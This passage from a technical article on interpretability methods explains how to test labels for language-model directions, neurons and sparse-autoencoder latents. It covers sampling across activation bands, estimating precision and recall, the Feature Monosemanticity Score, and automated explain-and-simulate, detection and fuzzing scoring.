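The BERT study covers one model and, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7, only the last layer. It also uses one vector per sentence, so the annotators had no heatmap showing which words mattered. But a newer experiment on a much larger model found a related problem. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Qwen3.6-27B for each of 334 known concepts, using 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. For each direction, they searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight best-matching passages. A language model then had to pick the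 right concept from ten descriptions.

A judge shown a direction's strongest examples from one corpus correctly identified what the direction stood for 61% of the time. When it was shown eight new texts known to contain the concept, it was right 99% of the time, so the task was easy, but the strongest examples were often not enough to identify the concept.

### Two concepts on one axis

A perfectly representative corpus wouldn't solve the problem, because strong examples can come almost entirely from one concept even when another is just as common. Suppose an axis responds to two concepts, A and B, and each activates it 10,000 times. The activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 5 for A and around 3 for B. At activation $a$, the ratio of A cases to B cases is

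$$\frac{e^{-(a-5)^2/2}}{e^{-(a-3)^2/2}} = e^{2(a-4)}$$

The two are equally common at an activation of 4. At 5, A is about 7 times as common, and at 7.9 it is about 2,400 times as common.

Nearly all of the top 20 will therefore be cases of A, which makes it easy to work out where they start. Twenty cases are 0.2% of A's 10,000, and a normal variable is more than 2.88 standard deviations above its mean 0.2% of the time, so the top 20 start near 7.9. For B, that is 4.88 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The expected number of B cases in the top 20 is

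$$10{,}000 \times 5.4 \times 10^{-7} \approx 0.005$$

Only about one such list in 190 would contain a case of B, though B causes half of the activations.

Reading further down the list isn't very efficient, because a tester would have to read about 430 examples before expecting to see one case of B. A bigger corpus makes B even rarer in the top 20, since those examples then come from further out in the tail. With ten times as much text, the expected number of B cases in the top 20 falls from 0.005 to 0.0015.

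The second concept is easy to find lower down:

| Activation | Cases of A | Cases of B | Share that are B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 228 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 6–7 | 1,359 | 13 | 1% |
| 5–6 | 3,413 | 214 | 6% |
| 4–5 | 3,413 | 1,359 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 1,359 | 3,413 | 72% |
| 2–3 | 214 | 3,413 | 94% |
| Below 2 | 14 | 1,587 | 99% |

If the tester took three random examples from each of these seven bands, they would read 21 examples instead of 20. About nine of those would be cases of B, so the tester could hardly miss it.

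Real activations sometimes look like this. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of several language models on labelled texts, such as news stories sorted by topic. On each coordinate of a layer's output, the activations for each topic were roughly normally distributed. On the coordinates that responded most strongly to a topic, the distributions for different topics had distinct means and limited overlap. The distributions overlapped much more on coordinates that responded less strongly.

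The strongest examples can even be about the wrong topic, as they were for one coordinate in Llama-3.2-3B. Among science and technology stories, those near the middle of the coordinate's distribution were about microprocessors. Those near the upper edge mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans and a stock exchange listing, and some near the lower edge included sport or world news. A list of the strongest technology examples would have made this coordinate look like an axis for the technology business.

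The figure of 0.005 depends on the extreme tail being normal, which the study doesn't establish. Its test accepts a distribution if the cumulative probabilities are within 10 percentage points of a normal curve, which is too loose to check the top 20 of 10,000 cases, since they make up only the last 0.2%. The measured distributions also had somewhat heavier tails than a normal one. The figure could therefore be far off for a real axis, but the top examples will still over-represent whichever concept produces the highest activations.

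### Telling the sources of error apart

Four different problems can make a set of top-activating examples misleading, and each has its own remedy.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only one corpus | The pattern changes in another corpus | Use several corpora and compare the activations as well as the patterns |
| Only the top of the range | Weaker examples don't fit the pattern | Sample from every activation band |
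| Near-duplicates | Many examples share a source or a long run of words | Remove near-copies and keep one example per document |
| Readers who find patterns in anything | They also find patterns in random sets, or disagree with each other | Mix in random sets without telling the readers which they are |

A quick way to check whether top examples depend on a single dataset is to count how many parts of a mixed corpus they come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that predict a particular next token, using the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets. Two is a fairly low threshold, and the count alone can't show whether a neuron has one meaning. A neuron for base64 would get most of its examples from code and web pages, and a neuron with a different meaning in each dataset could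 still meet the threshold.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well latents classify documents from the Pile, biology abstracts and chatbot responses. Latents from a 70-billion-parameter model did significantly better than those from an 8-billion-parameter model only on the chatbot responses, which resemble the text used to train the SAEs. Latents from a larger model therefore still need to be checked on other corpora.

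De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model label each of 512 latents from the 16 corpus passages that activated it most strongly. In separate prompts, the model used each label to predict which new passages would activate the latent. It correctly identified 71% of all activating passages, but only 37% of those in the lowest quarter of the activation range. Those weaker passages might contain a second concept, a fainter version of the first, or noise, and the tester has to read some of them to find out.

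Some standard tools already sample beyond the top activations. Zhang and Wang note that a method from the research group EleutherAI draws examples from all ten deciles of a latent's activations, while another method, N2G, uses up to 16 random nonzero activations.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) selects 1,000 texts from across the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI researchers had called "possibly monosemantic", the labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

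That is a good reason to re-examine the neuron, though not proof that it is polysemantic. The method always produces five clusters, even for a neuron with one meaning, so the tester has to judge whether the labels really differ. The method could also miss a second concept at lower activations. In the invented example, the top 1% of activations contains 200 cases, of which B accounts for about 0.25.

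**Near-duplicates.** A program can easily detect repeated text. For each of 2,000 latents, De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the 32 most strongly activating stored passages with each other. They found that 73% of pairs shared no three-token sequence. A few overlapping passages from the same document accounted for much of the average similarity.

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to provide a baseline. A simple baseline for pattern-finding is how often a reader finds patterns in random sets of examples. Finding patterns in 80% of top-activating sets is impressive if the same reader finds them in 14% of random sets, but not if they find them in 70%.

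Language models need this check too. The PRISM researchers grouped sentences into clusters at random and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. They scored a label by generating texts to match it and estimating the chance that the neuron was more active on one of those texts than on a control text. A useless label should score about 0.5. The best of five labels for a neuron averaged 0.68 with random clusters and 0.85 with real ones. Most of the excess over 0.5 with random clusters comes from picking the best of five, since the average over all five labels was only 0.54.

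Readers can also be wrong about individual examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters, even for clear concepts like "lizard". These errors matter more when a tester looks beyond the top examples, because the concept may be rare there. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Using several raters per image, or having the tester carefully check a small set, would reduce the problem.

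### Inputs generated to excite the axis

A corpus search can find only what the corpus contains. Testers can instead generate inputs that activate the axis strongly, as Erhan did for images in 2009. This is harder for text, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) presents a method that searches for prompts with the best trade-offs between high activation and fluency. Without the fluency requirement, a search can produce nonsense that is of little help to a reader. The method lets testers see how an axis responds to text slightly outside the usual range.

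De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write the text directly, a technique called activation inversion. They began with a copy of the model under study. The copy receives a direction $d$ and writes a text $x$. The original model then reads the text, and the copy's reward is the closest match between the direction and the original model's activation vector $h_t$ at any token $t$:

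$$s(d, x) = \max_t \cos\big(d,\ h_t(x)\big)$$

Training needs no labels, and anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model.

For each of 486 activation vectors from new documents, the researchers compared one generated text with the best passage from a 10-million-token corpus. After they subtracted the average activation, the generated texts had an average similarity of 0.76 to their targets, while the corpus passages averaged 0.57. The generated text was closer to the target in 92% of cases. Each doubling of the corpus raised the passages' average similarity by about 0.025. If that continued, they would match the generated texts at around 2 billion tokens, which isn't large by current standards, but the researchers didn't test any corpus above 10 million.

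The method also helps when the corpus has no good examples. On the 334 directions with known concepts, a judge identified the concept 96% of the time when shown eight generated texts, compared with 61% when shown corpus passages.

Results on SAE latents were more mixed. The best of eight generated texts activated the latent 89% of the time, but activated it more strongly than the best corpus passage only 31% of the time. Among the rarest quarter of latents, the best generated text activated the latent 62% of the time, compared with 97–98% in the other three quarters. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods that modify text to activate a chosen latent. Its 205 latents exclude any that are active less than 0.001% of the time, so a good score wouldn't show that a method can handle very rare latents.

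The failure rate also depended on what a latent responds to. In a larger sample, inversion failed on 1.6% of latents for topics and 4.5% for words, but on 25% for lists and tables and 38% for fixed templates. The typical failed latent was active 2,760 times in a corpus of 61 million tokens, so a shortage of real examples doesn't explain the failures. The researchers suggest that the direction alone doesn't specify the surrounding structure needed to activate the latent, which a corpus passage already includes.

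Generated texts also tend to repeat one version of a concept. For example, one latent responded to reports of scientific findings. Its top corpus passages covered disease genes, a cancer drug and newly detected variants, but nearly all the generated texts described an analysis that had identified many known compounds. The generated texts activated the latent slightly more than the top corpus passage did (17.0 against 15.7), but led to a narrower label. Across latents, labels based on generated texts covered 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus passages. The test favours corpus-based labels because its passages also came from a corpus, but choosing more varied generated texts didn't eliminate the difference.

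The examples that activate a direction most strongly can also fail to show what it means. The researchers trained small additions to the model that made a trigger word bring up unrelated words, such as "volcano" and "lava" after "lighthouse". They then gave the inversion model the direction that each addition writes to the residual stream. The texts it generated named the planted words 85% of the time, compared with 2% for the best-matching corpus passages. Yet the generated texts matched the directions about as weakly as the best corpus passages match random directions. The corpus passages matched slightly better, so choosing examples by activation would have favoured them.

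*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compared generated pictures with dataset examples for latents in a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many steps. One latent was especially active at three steps. At two of them, both the generated pictures and the dataset examples showed human figures, which makes "human figures" a more credible label than either source alone would. At the third, the generated picture was plain and uninformative.

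These methods usually search for the highest activation or the closest match, so they miss the same kinds of examples as a top-20 list. On the invented axis, a search for the highest activation would produce examples of A but not B. A tester could instead search for texts that bring the axis to about 3, where most activations come from B.

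## Measuring precision and recall over the whole activation range

Reading examples from every part of the activation range shows what an axis responds to, but precision and recall are needed to measure how closely it matches the concept. Precision is the fraction of active inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the fraction of inputs containing the concept that activate the axis. An axis may be active on tens of thousands of tokens, too many to judge by hand, so the tester has to estimate both from a sample.

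### Sampling by activation band

A random sample of active tokens usually contains very few strong activations, because weak ones are much more common. Testers can get around this by sampling from each part of the range separately:

1. Write down the concept, the level of detail and some rules for borderline cases.
2. Record the axis's activation on every token of a corpus, and divide the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width.
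3. Count the tokens in each band, $N_b$.
4. Draw a random sample of $n_b$ tokens from each band, with the text around them.
5. Shuffle the samples together, remove the heatmap colours, mark only the token in question, and mix in some tokens on which the axis is inactive.
6. Have a judge decide whether each marked token shows the concept, without seeing its activation or its band.
7. Weight each band's result by the number of tokens in the band.

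The tester has to hide the activations from the judge, because a judge who knows that an example is strong may give it the benefit of the doubt. Inactive tokens show whether the judge says yes to nearly everything. For a neuron that is almost never exactly zero, the tester also has to choose a cut-off for "active" and use separate bands for positive and negative values.

If the judge finds the concept in $k_b$ of the $n_b$ examples from a band, the band's estimated precision is $p_b = k_b/n_b$. Let $N_c$ be the number of tokens in the whole corpus that show the concept. Then

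$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_b N_b\, p_b}{\sum_b N_b}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_b N_b\, p_b}{N_c}$$

Activation-weighted precision also multiplies each band by its average activation $\bar a_b$, so that strong activations count for more:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_b N_b\, \bar a_b\, p_b}{\sum_b N_b\, \bar a_b}$$

Suppose an axis is active on 20,000 of the 10 million tokens in a corpus, and the concept occurs on 12,000 tokens in all.

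| Band (share of maximum activation) | Tokens | Share showing the concept | Tokens showing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 200 | 98% | 196 |
| 50–75% | 1,800 | 80% | 1,440 |
| 25–50% | 6,000 | 45% | 2,700 |
| 0–25% | 12,000 | 15% | 1,800 |
| All | 20,000 | 31% | 6,136 |

Precision is 6,136/20,000, or 31%, and recall is 6,136/12,000, or 51%. The top 20 examples would all come from the highest band, so we'd expect at most one of them not to fit the concept. A tester who sampled every band but forgot to reweight would average the four percentages and get 60%, nearly twice the true precision. Activation-weighted precision is 46%, using the middle of each band as its average activation.

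The standard error of the estimated precision is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \left(\frac{N_b}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of active tokens. With 50 judgements per band, this is about 4 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the two lowest bands. A simple random sample of 200 active tokens would do slightly better (3.3 points against 3.7), but only about two of the 200 would come from the highest band. Equal samples therefore cost a little accuracy in the overall figure and give a usable estimate for every band.

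Precision and recall also depend on how strong an activation has to be to count. The table below includes the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, a common way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number.

| Activations that count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 51% | 38% |
| Above 25% of maximum | 54% | 36% | 43% |
| Above 50% of maximum | 82% | 14% | 23% |
| Above 75% of maximum | 98% | 2% | 3% |

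At the cut-off where precision is 82%, the axis misses six out of seven instances of its concept. Reporting only the precision would be accurate but would hide those misses. Any single row can mislead, so it's better to report the whole table.

### Finding the cases an axis misses

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because the missed cases are scattered among the inactive tokens. In the invented corpus, 5,864 of the 9.98 million inactive tokens show the concept, or about one in 1,700. A tester who judged 10,000 random inactive tokens would expect to find about six missed cases. If that count were off by one standard error in either direction, the estimated recall could be as low as 43% or as high as 64%.

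Errors by the judge are an even bigger problem. If the judge wrongly accepted just one inactive token in 1,000, these errors would outnumber the real misses, and recall would appear to be 28% instead of 51%.

To avoid labelling a large sample by hand, a tester can choose a concept that a program can recognise or use a dataset that people have already labelled. A tester can also search for likely cases with a word list and judge only those, but that measures recall only on the obvious cases. An axis for sarcasm could have high recall on sarcastic sentences containing "yeah, right" and still miss most other sarcasm.

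### A latent for Arabic script

The Arabic-script latent in the small model of Bricken and colleagues is a good real example because a program can recognise the script. To score a string of text $s$, the researchers compared its probability in Arabic script with its probability in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this likelihood ratio takes a simple form:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

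The program sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string is in one of Unicode's Arabic blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Since $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.13%, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with one Latin letter scores about −16.4, so the score is nearly binary. For tokens that contain only part of a character, the researchers sampled real occurrences and used the share that came from Arabic script. A token's final score is the highest score of any string that ends with it, because the preceding text can also affect the latent.

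Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weakest activations still carry a lot of information about the script. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the program counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

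The researchers didn't report recall, but they found a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the program's score over 40 million tokens. For two rare yes-or-no variables, the correlation is roughly $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, which would put recall near 68%. This estimate is rough because the latent's activations are graded.

Other latents are active on some of the examples the main latent misses. The main latent was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic latent was active on exactly those tokens. When a character is split in two, the main latent is usually active only on the last part, while a different latent is active on the first. Low recall can therefore mean that the network represents the concept with several axes, or that a more specific latent has absorbed some of the cases.

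A mismatch can also come from an error in the program. The same model has a latent for DNA sequences, and the researchers looked at examples where it disagreed with a program that accepts only the letters A, T, C and G. In all but two, the latent had correctly activated on DNA that the program rejected, for instance because the sequence contained spaces. A latent for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with its program, which the researchers attribute mostly to the program also accepting other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers. Testers should read a sample of the disagreements before attributing them to the axis.

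### Ratings by activation strength

No program can recognise a concept like "popular tourist attractions", so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a language model as the judge. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and examined four latents closely. These responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on this scale:

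- 0: the concept is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text
- 2: it is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the marked text

Almost all strong activations closely matched the description, and the match got worse as activations weakened. The bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent was weakly active on text such as mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

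A tester has to decide which scores count as successes before calculating precision from such ratings. A weak activation on Alcatraz might get a 1 or a 2 for "Golden Gate Bridge", and counting 2s as successes could change the result a lot. The researchers also picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so their ratings aren't typical. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen latents were more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the previous layer.

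Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. On every sentence, the bridge latent had a higher average activation than any other latent. That is impressive for an SAE trained on Sonnet's middle-layer activations, but an encyclopaedia's definition is about the easiest case.

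The decline at lower activations also appears in newer models, as with the labels that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested on Qwen3.6-27B.

### Whether weak activations count

The invented axis has 31% precision when all activations count and 82% when only those above half the maximum count. Whether it detects its concept well therefore depends on what the weak activations are.

Weak activations may be noise that the network ignores. Templeton and colleagues aren't very concerned about them, since the largest activations affect the model most. They also observed that rounding small activations to zero can make a latent more specific without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* counts a latent as active only when its activation is above its average, which excludes weak activations. The matching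 Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found in a second model was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so some of the weak activity in the first model was probably an accident of training.

The evidence from reconstruction error is weaker than it looks, because the error depends on squared values, which can understate the combined effect of many weak activations. In the invented example, the lowest band accounts for about 30% of the axis's total activation but only 10% of its total squared activation. Removing that band would barely change the reconstruction, yet could remove almost a third of the axis's effect if effects are proportional to activation. Bricken and colleagues show that effects on the output of a one-layer model are roughly proportional to activation, but say there is no watertight argument that this holds for larger models.

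Weak activations could instead express low confidence. A latent in a one-layer model adds to the scores from which the model computes its output probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues expect its activation to track the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The invented axis roughly fits this pattern, since the odds that a token shows the concept rise by factors of about 5, 5 and 12 from one band to the next. On this reading, low precision is expected in the lowest band, and the 15% found there is still more than 100 times the base rate of 0.12%. Activation could also reflect how central an example is, with the bridge itself at the top of the range and other San Francisco landmarks near the bottom.

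The remaining possibility is that the axis has a second meaning, which would make it polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues accept that their latents may be somewhat polysemantic at low activations.

A tester can partly answer the question by sorting the failures. Of 50 examples from the lowest band of the invented axis, about 42 won't show the concept. If most of them are near misses, such as other suspension bridges, this is evidence for confidence or centrality. If a dozen are about tax law, there is probably a second concept. If they have nothing in common, noise becomes more likely, although the tester still has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The tester can easily miss a rare second meaning, since a concept that makes up 1% of a band has a 60% chance of being absent from 50 examples.

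It is safer to count an axis's weak activations until someone has shown that the network doesn't use them. This matters less for someone who only wants a detector, because they can ignore activations below a chosen cut-off.

### Classifiers made from one neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured precision and recall for individual MLP neurons. They studied more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each concept, they used sparse probing to find the best single neuron, fitted a simple classifier to its activation, and scored the classifier on new examples.

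Comparing precision with recall can suggest how a label is wrong. A neuron with high recall and low precision may represent something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. One neuron in the largest model was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that describe nouns. High precision with low recall suggests a concept narrower than the label, as with another neuron that was active on most verbs but not passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a network's concepts will be the ones people find convenient.

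The scores depend heavily on which examples without the concept the test set includes. If the concept is "politician" and the test set contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political could get a perfect score. If the non-politician examples are random tokens instead, a neuron that responds to people in general would do well, because few random tokens are names.

The result was more striking for compound words. The researchers looked for neurons that were active on pairs like "social security" but not on either word when it appeared in a different pair. Many neurons separated the two cases almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, these neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

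Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If a classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the examples without the concept, its precision is

$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept. A classifier with $r = 95\%$ and $f = 2\%$ is 98% precise when half of the examples show the concept. When one in 1,000 does, it is 4.5% precise. A score from a balanced test set therefore can't stand in for precision on ordinary text.

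One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95. When the researchers counted its activations on a larger sample, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which had been too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. "Titles" seems a good label for this neuron, but the F1 alone would have supported "research paper titles", which is too narrow.

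Some neurons looked much closer to monosemantic. One was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go, and another was active on French text. Gurnee and colleagues still did not call them monosemantic, because a very rare second meaning wouldn't show up in random samples. They suggest checking a neuron's strongest activations on text where the concept should be absent. The French neuron, for instance, was also active on French names in non-French text.

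### Selective top images, mostly missed butterflies

Image networks provide an extreme case of high precision at the top of the activation range. In 2015, Bolei Zhou's team called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues compared this measure with several others in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?* (2020), using 5,210 units of AlexNet and about 720,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

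One unit easily qualified as a detector of monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its top 60 images. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so the unit's recall at that cut-off was 5%. It was active on all but 72 of the monarchs, so counting every activation would raise its recall to 94%. However, it was active on more than 120,000 images in total, so its precision would then be about 1%.

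No cut-off between these extremes rescues the unit. Gale and colleagues looked for the one with the highest informedness, which is

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where specificity is the share of other images that fall below the cut-off. The unit reached 0.82 out of a possible 1, which sounds good. Yet about 99% of the images above that cut-off weren't monarchs. Because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the dataset, even a small share of the other images is enough to swamp them.

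A measure based on average activations was just as misleading. It compares the average for one class, $\mu_A$, with the average for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The butterfly unit scored 0.92. It was inactive on more than 80% of all images, and those zeros kept its average activation for the other classes low, no matter how many images from those classes activated it strongly.

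Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable detector should have some cut-off at which precision and recall are both above 50%. The invented axis fails this test at every cut-off in the table, while the invented poodle latent passes with 90% on both.

The study shows that the unit isn't a monarch detector, but it doesn't show that the unit is polysemantic. Gale and colleagues tested units only against the network's output classes, so a unit that detects orange-and-black patterns would fail the test for every class. They say the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs.

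### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A poor match may mean that the right concept isn't on the tester's list. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) addressed this by combining simple concepts into longer labels. Their program starts with the single concepts that best fit a neuron, joins them to others with AND, OR and AND NOT, keeps the ten best combinations, and repeats. It scores fit by IoU, the overlap measure used in Network Dissection.

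Adding "or" to a label broadens it, which can raise precision but may lower recall, while adding "and not" narrows it and can have the opposite effects. Both helped on the last convolutional layer of an image network trained to recognise places, where the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099 as the maximum label length grew from one concept to ten. One neuron's best single-concept label was "bullring", but the longer labels showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

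Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful neurons had odd labels. One, labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seemed to detect vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for, and another detected water that wasn't blue.

Longer labels need testing on new images, like any explanation with extra parts. At an IoU of 0.099, about 90% of the combined area is unmatched. The image experiment included only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations, so its labels don't cover the rest of the range.

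A high IoU can be uninformative too. In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one neuron had an IoU of 0.586 with a label that required a noun in the first sentence and excluded "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Most sentence pairs probably meet those conditions, and the researchers marked the neuron's role as unclear.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

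Precision and recall describe one axis at a time. They don't show whether other axes carry the same concept, which is what the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) adds. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, compute it from texts labelled as having or lacking a concept:

1. Train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the latents. Its first question picks out the most informative latent. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy with that latent alone.
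2. Remove the latent and train a new tree. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the best remaining latent.
3. Return to the original tree and let it use more latents. Let $G$ be the average gain in accuracy over $A_0$.

The score combines the three results:

$$\text{FMS} = A_0 \cdot \frac{2(A_0 - A_1) + (1 - G)}{2}$$

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the ideal case, one latent identifies the concept perfectly ($A_0 = 1$), removing it reduces accuracy to chance ($A_1 = 0.5$), and adding other latents gains nothing ($G = 0$), so the score is 1. In the paper's example of an ordinary SAE, the best latent has 75% accuracy. Removing it lowers accuracy by only 5 points, and adding others raises it by 21 points on average, which gives a score of about 0.34.

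Härle and colleagues used the score to compare ordinary SAEs with "guided" ones, whose training ties a chosen latent to each labelled concept. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. On Llama-3-8B, the ordinary SAE averaged 0.27 and the guided one 0.52. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of a single guided latent.

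The ordinary SAE may have been a weak baseline. It allowed 2,048 latents to be active on each token, whereas Templeton and colleagues' much larger SAEs averaged fewer than 300. Training the guided SAE on labels for the tested concepts was also meant to raise its score on them.

The score is also hard to interpret because it is 0.25, not 0, when no latent contains any information about a concept ($A_0 = A_1 = 0.5$ and $G = 0$). The ordinary SAE's score of 0.27 is barely higher, even though its best latents averaged 70% accuracy when used alone. A tester should therefore report the three parts of the score separately.

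The score also needs labelled concepts, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* describes as the main limitation. A more serious limitation is that the score can be high when only one latent identifies a concept, even if that latent also responds to other concepts. For example, a latent may be active on both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the test passages are only about Socrates and other philosophers, and no other latent identifies Socrates, this latent gets a perfect score because Los Angeles never comes up.

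## Scoring a written label with a language model

To measure precision and recall, someone must first choose a concept, but an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents that nobody has looked at. Researchers therefore automate both the labelling and the testing. One language model, the explainer, reads examples that activate an axis and writes a label. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the axis is active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score. Researchers often treat this score as a measure of the axis, although it also depends on the label, the scorer and the test examples.

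### Explain, then simulate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 for both jobs. GPT-4 first read texts with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short label. Then it had to simulate the neuron, which means predicting its activation on every token of some test sequences from the label. The test set is "top-and-random", a mixture of the sequences that activate the neuron most strongly and random ones. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$ over all the tokens together:

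$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the text is "The poodle barked at the beagle", with one token per word, and the invented poodle latent has activations of (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 1.5). Given the label "poodles", a scorer might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. Given "dogs", it might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10), which lowers the correlation to 0.81. The first prediction is 0 for "beagle", but its correlation is still close to 1 because the largest activations influence it most.

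Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of the labels (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 on a sample of 400 of the labelled neurons. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 3% of the variance in activation.

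Low scores don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI points out that a low-scoring neuron could represent a single concept that people have no words for, and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans did.

Simulation is still in use. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to label latents of its own residual stream, with Neuronpedia's labels as examples. Its labels for new latents had an average simulation score of 0.451, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's labels. These scores are much higher than the GPT-2 XL average, but they come from different axes, texts and scorers, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

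### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few snippets, and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label.

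With the label "poodles", a detection item could be "a poodle asleep on the porch" (the right answer is yes) or "a ship unloading at the dock" (no). A fuzzing item could be the first snippet with marks around "poodle" (yes) or around "porch" (no). Either test can use balanced accuracy as its score, which gives the two kinds of item equal weight:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\Big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{positive item}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{negative item})\Big)$$

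Scoring a latent on 100 snippets takes fewer than 20,000 input tokens, compared with about 105,000 for the more efficient form of simulation. Using fewer tokens lets a tester include weak activations. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating snippets per latent, ten from each decile of its activations, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The same label can score very differently on different tests. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the label described verbs that connect a subject to further details about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer can easily match a marked "is" to that description. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because sentences with such verbs are common and the latent is active on few of them. Another latent's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation.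 The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the latent.

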